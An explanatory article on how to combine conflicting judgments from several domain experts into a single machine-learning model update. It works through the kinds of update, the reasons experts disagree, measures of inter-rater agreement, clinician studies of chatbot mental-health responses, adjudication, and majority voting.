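# Combining conflicting feedback from several domain experts into one update of a machine learning model

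## From several experts' feedback to one model update

Machine learning models in medicine, law and public administration usually need correction after their first training, and the people best able to identify their faults are often specialists in the field who know little about machine learning. Combining expert feedback means turning the judgments of several such specialists into one change to the model. This is difficult because the specialists often disagree, and the team in charge of the model can release only one new version. Methods for handling the disagreement come from statistics, voting theory and machine learning.

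For example, a patient writes to a medical question-answering model that her left calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight two days ago, and the model's reply is to see a doctor within the next day or two. Five clinicians review the reply. Two are worried about a blood clot and would send her to the emergency department now. Two think the reply is right. The fifth would have told her to rest the leg at home and monitor it.

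The example is invented, but *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real one. Five emergency physicians, blinded and working independently, rated each patient message or similar case on a four-step scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 217 of 667 cases, their ratings were too far apart to count as agreement.

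The clinicians here are *domain experts*, specialists in the field where the model is used, who don't need to know how it works internally. The *practitioner* is the person or team that maintains the model and changes it. An *update* is the change from the current model to the next one. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns several experts' judgments into one target for the update. The choice of rule matters even on a panel of five. If the practitioner orders the five judgments from mildest to most urgent and takes the middle one, the reply stays as it is. If she counts votes, she gets a tie, and if she breaks it towards the more urgent level, as clinical convention would suggest, the patient goes to the emergency department.

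### The feedback–update scheme

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to describe how an expert's remark leads to a changed model. It classifies feedback as observation-level or domain-level. Observation-level feedback concerns the model's behaviour on a few specific cases ("this patient should go to the emergency department"). Domain-level feedback concerns its behaviour in general ("swelling in one leg only is always urgent"). An expert can give either kind without knowing anything about the model. The practitioner can't always tell which kind they have received. A clinician who corrects the calf reply may mean this patient or every patient with one swollen leg, and someone has to ask or guess.

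They classify the update by the part of the training procedure that the practitioner changes. In supervised learning, where every training example comes with a target answer, training solves

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs $(x, y)$. In the running example, $x$ is a patient's message and $y$ is the level of urgency the reply should convey. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\Theta$ is the set of all parameter settings the practitioner allows. The loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on one pair. The sum is the total loss over the dataset, and "arg min" denotes the setting in $\Theta$ that makes this total smallest. The current model uses that setting, $\hat{\theta}$.

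The practitioner can change three parts of the formula. She can replace the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with a new one, $\mathcal{D}'$. She can replace the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with $\mathcal{L}'$, commonly by adding a penalty: $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \mathcal{R}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is large when the model lacks the property the expert asked for and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Or she can change the parameter space from $\Theta$ to $\Theta'$, for instance by ruling out some settings. Solving the altered problem gives the updated model, $\tilde{\theta}$. The two levels of feedback and three kinds of change make six combinations, and Chen and colleagues found existing techniques for each.

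| | Change to the dataset | Change to the loss function | Change to the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback on single cases** | Experts label new cases or relabel old ones | Experts state the cost of each mistake, or say which pairs of people the model should treat alike | Experts add or remove an input feature |
| **Feedback on general behaviour** | The practitioner turns a stated rule into labels for unlabelled cases | The practitioner writes a stated property as a penalty | Experts edit the weights of a simple model, or choose among candidate models |

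The scheme leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Many of the scheme's techniques come from work that involved no domain experts, but Chen and colleagues include them because a practitioner could apply them to an expert's feedback.

### One clinician's request, and a second clinician's opposite

Chen and colleagues show that a single request can take any of the three routes, using the example of a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The same is true of a clinician's request. Suppose an emergency physician asks that the model recommend the emergency department whenever a message reports swelling in only one leg. Let $S$ be the set of such messages in the training data, and let $p_E(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to "emergency department now" for message $x$.

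For a dataset update, the practitioner relabels every message in $S$ as an emergency, perhaps writes some more messages of the same kind, and retrains. For a loss function update she leaves the labels alone and adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{R}_E = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} p_E(x)$$

which is zero when the model is certain of "emergency" on every message in $S$ and one when it gives that answer no probability at all. (Chen and colleagues describe a fairness penalty of this form.) For a parameter space update she admits only models that already comply, say those with $p_E(x) \geq 0.9$ for every $x$ in $S$. In a simple linear model she might just raise the weight on one-sided swelling by hand.

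When only one physician makes a request, the choice among these three kinds of update is mostly a matter of convenience, and Chen and colleagues point out that different kinds can sometimes lead to the same parameters. Now suppose a family doctor on the panel asks for the opposite, that the same messages get "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", which the model gives with probability $p_V(x)$. A short calculation shows that the three kinds of update now give different results. The results below assume a model flexible enough to treat the messages in $S$ separately from the rest.

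Suppose the practitioner puts both labels into the dataset, so that each message in $S$ appears once as an emergency and once as a visit. The two copies of a message $x$ together add $-\log p_E(x) - \log p_V(x)$ to the usual logarithmic loss, and this sum is smallest when each probability is one half. The new model then favors neither label, but the reply to the patient has to recommend one, so something outside the training has to decide which.

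If she instead adds both penalties to the loss, with weights $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_V$, the total penalty is lowest when the answer with the larger weight gets all the probability, because the two probabilities cannot sum to more than one. With equal weights, every split between the two answers gives the same total penalty, so the labels already in the data before the panel was consulted determine the split. If she imposes both requests as constraints on the parameter space, no model satisfies them, because $p_E(x)$ and $p_V(x)$ cannot both be 0.9.

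The same dispute can therefore produce a compromise, a model that follows the doctor with the larger $\lambda$, or no model at all, depending on a choice that looked purely technical. A practitioner who sets $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_V$ to get good results on a test set may not notice that she has also decided whose advice patients will get.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) compares three ways to make LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model, score proposals as a particular expert would: prompting, fine-tuning (further training on an expert's examples) and model editing (a targeted change to the parameters from a few examples). The study aims to match each of its nine experts individually. It does not address how to combine their feedback into one model, which a practitioner with a single release has to do.

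### The question left open in 2022

Chen and colleagues' scheme handled one expert at a time, and their open questions included "How does a practitioner perform an update after receiving feedback from multiple experts?" They suggested an aggregation mechanism but warned that every such mechanism is "value-laden", since some mechanisms might favor one expert over others and some tie-breaking rules might under-represent some experts. They expected contradictory feedback to be difficult to settle even with a sensible mechanism. They called for a framework that could take in different types of feedback and allow various aggregation schemes, and for ways to make the value choices explicit.

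This statement dates from May 2022, and the journal version, *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), repeats it almost word for word. The warning is one sentence in both versions, supported by citations, mostly to work on collective choice, but not by a new argument or experiment. The reason given, that *some* mechanisms might favour an expert, is also too narrow to establish that *every* mechanism embodies values. That claim needs a separate argument about what any rule has to decide. The calf panel does illustrate the point about ties. If the practitioner always breaks them upwards, the two cautious clinicians win every tie with colleagues who would wait.

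Related work already existed in 2022. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement among annotators and describes models dating back to 1979. But those works are about labels, which belong to one column of the table above. There is much less work on panels in which some experts relabel cases, others state rules, and others object to an input feature. Practitioners also rarely track stakeholders' feedback systematically, even when they ask for it, according to *FeedbackLogs* (2023), which proposes a tool for documenting that feedback and the resulting updates.

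### Why experts disagree

How a practitioner should handle a split panel depends on why the experts disagree. On the calf message, the fifth clinician may have missed the words about the flight. This would be *disagreement from error*, in which at least one expert is mistaken about a question that has a right answer. He would probably change his mind if he were shown the line again.

The emergency physicians and their two colleagues, by contrast, might agree on the chance of a clot, say one in twenty, and still differ on whether that chance justifies a night in a waiting room. As Linzmayer and colleagues note, advice that is not urgent enough can delay care for a serious condition, while advice that is too urgent adds to crowding in emergency departments. Clinicians who weigh these harms differently are in *disagreement over standards*, which means they apply different defensible criteria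 to the same case. Rereading the message will not resolve this disagreement.

Two other causes can produce the same pattern of ratings. The clinicians may be working from different information. For example, one might know that a nearby clinic offers same-day leg scans, or might assume something about the patient's history that the message doesn't state and the others don't assume. The clinicians may also have read the question differently, so that one rated what the patient should do while another rated whether the reply was acceptable as a first response.

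*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes a similar division, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It distinguishes error, ambiguity in the instructions, "impossibility" (the data do not contain enough information to determine an answer) and subjectivity, with a separate category for annotators who are unsuited to the task. Its definition of error is narrower than the one above, covering only failure to follow instructions. Each source of disagreement needs its own remedy. Feedback or retraining may help an annotator who makes mistakes, but it cannot supply the patient's age when a message omits it. The paper cites a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error, and rejected and refused to pay large numbers of annotators although the task was more likely at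 fault.

Their remedies for subjectivity, though, are better instructions and a refined labelling scheme. These call for some caution, because an instruction such as "when in doubt, choose the more urgent level" raises agreement by letting whoever writes it pick the standard.

It is unclear how common each cause is among real experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' verdicts on whether a model's answers to health questions met given criteria. When the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. These results favour missing information and differing readings as causes, but only weakly, because these categories account for about 3% of the variation in disagreement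 and most of the rest is unexplained.

By contrast, when a physician reviewed 20 of the most divided cases in Linzmayer and colleagues' study, the disagreement came more often from resolving the same clinical question differently than from overlooking it. The sample is small, and the tasks differ because choosing a level of care requires a decision about risk, while checking an answer against a criterion may not.

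Giving experts the same case twice, some weeks apart, can help a practitioner tell settled standards from random slips, because only the standards should recur. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers have proposed this use of repeated ratings but that hardly anyone collects them, with only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research doing so. The test cannot distinguish a firm misconception from a firm principle, since a clinician will repeat either one.

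Disagreement caused by error calls for a different kind of aggregation than disagreement caused by differing standards. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, there is a correct outcome, each vote is a noisy perception of it, and the voting rule should infer the truth from the votes. The paper starts from Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on voters who each rank two candidates correctly with a probability above one half. For example, if five clinicians independently judge correctly with probability 0.7, the majority is right about 84% of the time. In the second view, voters want different things, and the rule should find an acceptable compromise. With no correct outcome to estimate, a larger panel gives a better picture of what clinicians want but does not show that the majority's standard is correct.

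We cannot determine statistically which view applies. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if votes may depend on one another even given the correct outcome, every voting rule gives the best estimate of that outcome under some model of the noise. A statistical justification for a rule is therefore not evidence that a correct outcome exists. Independence is also a strong assumption for experts who trained together or work in the same department.

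A model that treats a difference of standards as error will tend to discount experts whose standards are in the minority. The oldest family of models that Xu and Jurgens describe assumes that each case has a single hidden true label and attributes departures from it to the annotator's unreliability. If a panel has one emergency physician and four family doctors who are more willing to wait, such a model will tend to treat her caution as inaccuracy and give her less weight in the next update.

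## How much experts disagree, and what discussion can settle

Before giving any expert less weight, a practitioner can measure how much the panel disagrees and see how much disagreement remains after the experts discuss it. But one measure of agreement can be high while another is low for the same ratings, and experts can all agree by the end of a meeting without having changed their minds.

### Measuring agreement

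Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two physicians read the same 100 messages and each flags 10 as emergencies, with only 2 in common. They agree on those 2 and on the 82 that neither flags, so their percentage agreement is 84%. But if each had flagged 10 messages at random, they would still agree on about 82%, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

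*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the pair's agreement beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each physician had flagged half of the messages and they had still agreed on 84, the agreement expected by chance would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.68.

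Real data show the same effect. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. On one set of questions they agreed 74.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. On another they agreed 75.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, because 72.5% of the answers in that set were "False".

When experts score cases on a numerical scale, researchers often report the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. A common version splits the variance of the scores into three parts:

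$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \sigma^2_{\text{experts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between cases. In the denominator, $\sigma^2_{\text{experts}}$ is the variance from some experts being stricter than others on every case, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ covers everything else, including slips. By a common convention, values of the ratio below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. This formula gives the reliability of one expert's score. Dividing $\sigma^2_{\text{experts}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ by $k$ gives the reliability of the average of $k$ experts' scores, which is higher.

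*Krippendorff's alpha* works for categories as well as scales, with any number of experts and with some ratings missing:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same case, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of case. Researchers usually hesitate to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. A negative alpha means that ratings of the same case differ more, on average, than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool.

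If two experts give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 3, their scores never differ by more than a point. But the ICC is zero, because the scores don't vary from one response to the next. Alpha is about −0.5, because two ratings of the same response differ two times in three, while two ratings from the whole pool differ only four times in nine. Yet $r_{WG}$, which compares the spread of ratings on a case with the spread that blind guessing across the scale would produce, is 0.83. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), in which people rated how much test questions demand of a model, treats a value above 0.7 on this index as good agreement.

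### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) used the ICC and alpha to study how psychiatrists judge chatbots. They wrote 90 prompts imitating users with mental health problems, nine for each of ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with a delusion. The prompts varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every prompt, giving 360 responses.

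Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, attended a 90-minute calibration session. They then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described each level in words.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
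| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

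Every single-rater ICC is in the poor range. Alpha is negative for four factors and lowest for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help.

Jafari and colleagues also compared topics by the average distance of the three scores from their mean. On this measure, scores of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The average was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the psychiatrists disagreed least. They report that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, the most safety-critical topics. That is roughly right, although their table puts responses that might reinforce hallucinations slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is modest, at 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). The extreme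 cases are stronger evidence, since seven of the ten responses with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm.

Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical orientations. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed responses that could not hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and failed safe replies that were so cold they made someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user.

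The experts' orientations conflicted most on boundaries. C gave a high score only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, so C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement is principled and that neither aggregating their ratings nor adding more raters can resolve it. They also conclude that averaging the ratings produces a compromise that matches no psychiatrist's judgment.

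### What three raters can establish

The study gives good evidence that the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave the same score for boundaries 332 times, which can't plausibly be an accident. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the researchers could not check whether they would repeat their judgments. That check is hardly needed for boundaries, but it would be more useful for a factor like correctness, where the psychiatrists' mean scores are within half a point of each other and ordinary slips could explain more of the disagreement.

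Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric's instructions rather than from principle. Level 2 for boundaries begins with "No disclaimer", and level 4 asks for a clear statement of the chatbot's role. C scored close to this wording, while A applied a looser standard. Level 2 also mentions overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, so a response that neither includes a disclaimer nor oversteps has no obvious score. A practitioner could find out how much the instructions matter by asking separately whether the response says it comes from an AI, which anyone can check, and whether it should, which is where A and C differ.

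Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a response a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. The negative alpha is also what one would expect if C were stricter on every response, so the psychiatrists need not have ranked the responses in opposite orders.

In the study's rubric, a 5 on either of the two harm factors means no foreseeable harm. The researchers, however, read C's high scores on these factors as a sign that C saw the most danger, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C found the responses less dangerous than A and B did, but also less empathetic. A clinician could well hold both views, but together they fit less well with the account of C as a uniformly strict rater.

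The ICCs may also be low because the four models, all capable, gave responses of similar quality to the same prompts. Most of the mean scores lie between 3.5 and 4.8. When responses differ little in quality, the ICC is low even if the experts give similar scores.

If the overall single-rater ICC of 0.269 is right, the ICC formula implies that the average rating of nine such psychiatrists would reach 0.75, the threshold for excellent reliability. For boundaries, it would take 32 psychiatrists. The average of a large enough panel therefore doesn't depend much on who was invited, but that doesn't show that the average is the right standard for a chatbot. This is probably what Kiana Jafari, the study's first author, means when she says in Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* that it doesn't matter whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 experts.

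Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how psychiatrists in general divide. The confidence interval around the overall ICC is narrow (0.245 to 0.293) because there were many responses, but a fourth psychiatrist could change the figure considerably. With one psychiatrist per orientation, we can't separate the effect of the orientation from that of the person. Jafari and colleagues therefore call their result an existence proof, meaning that such disagreement occurs in at least one careful study, and ask for replication with other panels. They have since informally polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference talk, who according to Stanford split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This suggests that the division isn't peculiar to the original three, though it can't show that the voters hold consistent clinical philosophies.

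### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

Other recent figures look better, but readers cannot correct them for chance agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious situations. OpenAI calls the agreement fair, but its announcement omits the share of responses that the clinicians found undesirable, which the correction requires. Agreement of 71–77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if two clinicians each call half of the responses undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each calls a fifth undesirable.

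In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a recommended treatment, and had two oncologists independently review 50 of them. The oncologists chose among four labels: supported, partially supported, unsupported, or insufficient information. They agreed on 34 of the 50 cases (68%), and kappa was 0.553. That is slightly higher than the kappa for 77% agreement on two evenly used labels, because chance produces less agreement when there are four labels.

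Comparing the kappas would not be fair either. The researchers chose 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems had disagreed about them, so the sample was harder than usual. Agreement also varied greatly by type of case, so a different mix of cases would have given a different kappa for the same two oncologists. Oncologist A matched the study's reference labels on all 50 cases. Oncologist B matched them on 19 of the 20 unsupported treatments but on only 1 of the 10 cases with insufficient information. In seven of the 16 disagreements, A followed the written definitions, which require information about the patient's general fitness and earlier treatments, while B considered the available genetic evidence sufficient.

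Who is on the panel can affect agreement as much as which cases they judge. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators working in changing teams looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mostly because of who was on the team. Similarly, in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), two of the five legal annotators regularly differed from the other three when assessing simplified legal text, and on one of the tasks alpha was weak although percentage agreement was high.

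On HealthBench, by contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. A rater's strictness probably matters less when they check an answer against a stated criterion than when they score empathy on a five-point scale.

These figures therefore don't show that oncologists agree more than psychiatrists, or that OpenAI's clinicians agree more than either group. They are more useful for comparing factors or types of case within a single project. Jafari and colleagues recommend computing reliability separately for each factor before deciding how to combine the ratings, and sending the items raters disagree on most to a human reviewer.

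### Discussion before aggregation

Some disagreements disappear when someone reviews the answers. In the larger of the two sets of records in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, the experts gave matching answers to 65.2% of 500 questions. Of the cases that went to adjudication, 39.2% were equivalent answers in different words, 36.4% were differences of no clinical importance, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. A practitioner who trained on the raw answers would have treated all of these cases as conflicts.

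In the classical *Delphi method*, experts answer in writing, read an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, and answer again over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to use rank to sway the panel. Some projects use the name for a meeting, which removes this protection. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, five of the researchers rated 900 items, with three people rating each item. They then met and discussed every item whose highest and lowest ratings differed by two or more points, until they reached a consensus.

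*Panel adjudication* also relies on discussion, usually among the experts who gave the conflicting answers. The classic study is of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that specialists grade from photographs of the eye. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compared the majority grade of three retinal specialists working independently with the grade the panel reached by adjudication. The two grades were usually close, with a weighted kappa (a version that counts large differences more heavily) of 0.91. But the majority grade missed 11.9% of the cases that adjudication put at moderate disease or worse, and adjudication raised grades more often than it lowered them.

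This is probably because a majority vote discards a lesion that only one specialist noticed, whereas in a discussion that specialist can point it out to the others. Adjudication also revealed a discrepancy over swelling near the centre of the retina, and the specialists reassessed the affected images against the standard definition.

A practitioner can also improve the instructions before anyone rates a case. In *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), several people labelled the emotions in recordings of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters), was 0.094 in the batch before a calibration workshop and 0.313 in the batch after it. The batches contained different recordings, so the workshop may not account for the whole rise.

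In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) replaced broad scales with seven yes-or-no questions about how a model responds to someone with psychosis. They consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, tried the questions on three sample prompts, and rewrote the questions on which raters agreed poorly. Two raters then judged 64 responses independently, reached a kappa of 0.80, and settled their differences by reviewing the cases together.

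*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison to Jafari and colleagues' study. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Many of the 30 items on their form covered behaviour visible in the text, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The clinicians trained together beforehand and received general feedback after every 30 conversations. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77 on one of the topics that had most divided the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study.

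The two studies differ in too many ways to credit the form alone for the higher agreement. All six clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study worked for Spring Health, which also employs most of the researchers, and people from one workplace may share habits that three unconnected psychiatrists do not. The clinicians still differed in about a quarter of comparisons, and the most common mismatch was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. Even so, the result is evidence against any general claim that clinicians cannot agree about chatbots and suicide.

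### Errors corrected or dissent given up

When agreement rises, the experts may have corrected mistakes, or some may have stopped defending a view they still hold, and the agreement figure is the same in both cases. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their panel, for three reasons. First, longer calibration might produce conformity when the researchers wanted independent judgment. Second, the psychiatrists understood the rubric but disagreed about what a chatbot should do, so agreement would have required someone to abandon a clinical philosophy. Third, adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer, but "There's no blood test for a good response," as psychiatrist B put it.

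The third reason is the strongest, and it explains why retinopathy is a poor guide to psychiatry. A lesion is either in the photograph or not, and a specialist who has overlooked one will usually accept the correction. Even so, the 11.9% figure is calculated by treating the adjudicated grade as correct, so it measures only how much discussion changed. We have to infer from the nature of the task that the changes were improvements.

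*ROBoto2* (2025) describes two reviewers who independently assessed 20 clinical trials for risk of bias. One tended to choose "some concerns" or "high risk", while the other more often chose "low risk" when the available information seemed sufficient. They held one meeting, went back to the official guidance, and agreed on every question. The guidance may have given them a shared standard, but a consistent difference in caution rarely disappears after one meeting. The reviewers would need to rate a new set of trials separately to show whether they now shared a standard or had only agreed on the answers for these 20 trials.

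Clearer criteria can also raise agreement because whoever wrote them has already picked the standard. In the rubric that Bentley and colleagues used, failing to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI counts as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Psychiatrists A and C could apply this rule and agree on every response while still disagreeing about whether the reminder matters.

Two groups that each consult clinicians can therefore write criteria that conflict. Reese and colleagues count it as a fault if a response challenges the user's delusion, because this may drive the user to look for evidence that supports it. OpenAI, which worked with more than 170 clinicians, gives an example of good behaviour in which the reply tells a frightened user that no aircraft or outside force can steal their thoughts. Raters could agree almost perfectly under either standard, but their agreement would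 not show which is better for patients. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, also warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree highly while amplifying their shared biases.

Removing a dissenting rater can also raise agreement. For a second set of recordings, from people without Alzheimer's disease, *DementiaBank-Emotion* dropped one of its four raters, whose labels diverged from the others', and kappa for the remaining three was 0.254. The dropped rater may have misunderstood the task, but excluding raters for low agreement would just as readily remove a careful rater who held a minority view.

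Another concern is that seniority can decide the outcome. Some procedures explicitly give a senior expert the final decision. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study of a national screening programme in Thailand, two retinal specialists graded each adjudicated image up to three times, and if they still disagreed, a separate senior specialist set the grade alone. This procedure at least makes the senior's influence visible. In an open meeting, a junior clinician may defer to a department head without anyone noticing, and the panel will report a consensus.

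Independent ratings prevent this while the experts are rating, though perhaps not beforehand. In Bentley and colleagues' study, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. They split two to one on 113 ratings, and the psychologist dissented in only 7 of them. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the number would have been about 38. The psychologists may have applied the rubric more accurately, or the training may have taught everyone to read it as a psychologist would, and the figures fit both explanations.

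To tell whether experts corrected an error or just deferred to their colleagues, a practitioner can collect ratings before they talk and again, privately, some weeks later. On the calf panel, the clinician who overlooked the flight should keep his corrected answer, while an emergency physician who only deferred will probably go back to recommending the emergency department. The practitioner can also ask for a reason with every changed rating. A clinician who cites a line in the message has probably corrected an error, whereas one who cites a colleague's experience may be deferring. Sometimes the practitioner can also check the outcome. A scan will show whether the patient had a clot, but not whether a one-in-twenty chance of finding one was worth a night in the waiting room.

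## Combining labels by votes, averages and soft labels

After the experts have finished rating and discussing, the practitioner has a table with a row for each case and a column for each expert, and some rows still contain conflicting answers. The simplest way to update the model is to turn each row into one training target and retrain. The target can be the answer most experts gave, the average of their answers, or the share of experts who gave each answer.

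### The case for majority voting

The main argument for a *majority vote* is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each expert independently gives the right one with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the majority of an odd-sized panel is more likely to be right than one expert alone, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows. The earlier figure of 84% for five experts with $p = 0.7$ is the chance that three, four or five of them are right:

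$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four experts are right. With eleven such experts, the majority would be right 92% of the time, and with 25 it would be right 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single expert. For example, if five experts are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

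Some evidence suggests that combining real experts' labels helps. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach*, a model trained on labels that gastroenterology fellows agreed on had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 87.05 out of 100. The best model trained on one annotator's labels scored 84.82, although it had more training images. Some of the gain may come from leaving out the images the fellows disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

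Majority votes decide a large share of the labels in some medical datasets. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a surgical resident, a faculty surgeon and a medical graduate student independently judged 1,018 images. All three agreed on 480 images and split two to one on 536. Each vote counted equally, so the resident and the student could outvote the faculty surgeon, the most experienced of the three.

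### Shared mistakes and missing answers

Experts with the same training are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose that on one case in five, something all five experts were taught misleads them, so each is right only 30% of the time, and that each is right 80% of the time on the other cases. Each expert is still right on 70% of cases overall, but the majority is right on 79%, instead of the 84% it would reach if their mistakes were independent. On the misleading cases, the majority is right only 16% of the time, about half as often as a single expert.

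Adding more experts with the same training barely helps. The majority's accuracy peaks at just under 81% and then falls back towards 80%, because a very large panel is almost always right on the ordinary cases and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. One or two experts who trained elsewhere may help more. The practitioner can't detect shared mistakes by measuring agreement, because they raise it.

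The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, but a disagreement over standards does not have one. If Jafari and colleagues had decided their "boundaries" scores by majority, psychiatrist C's 2 would have become the final score only when A or B also gave a 2. That result would be no evidence about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI.

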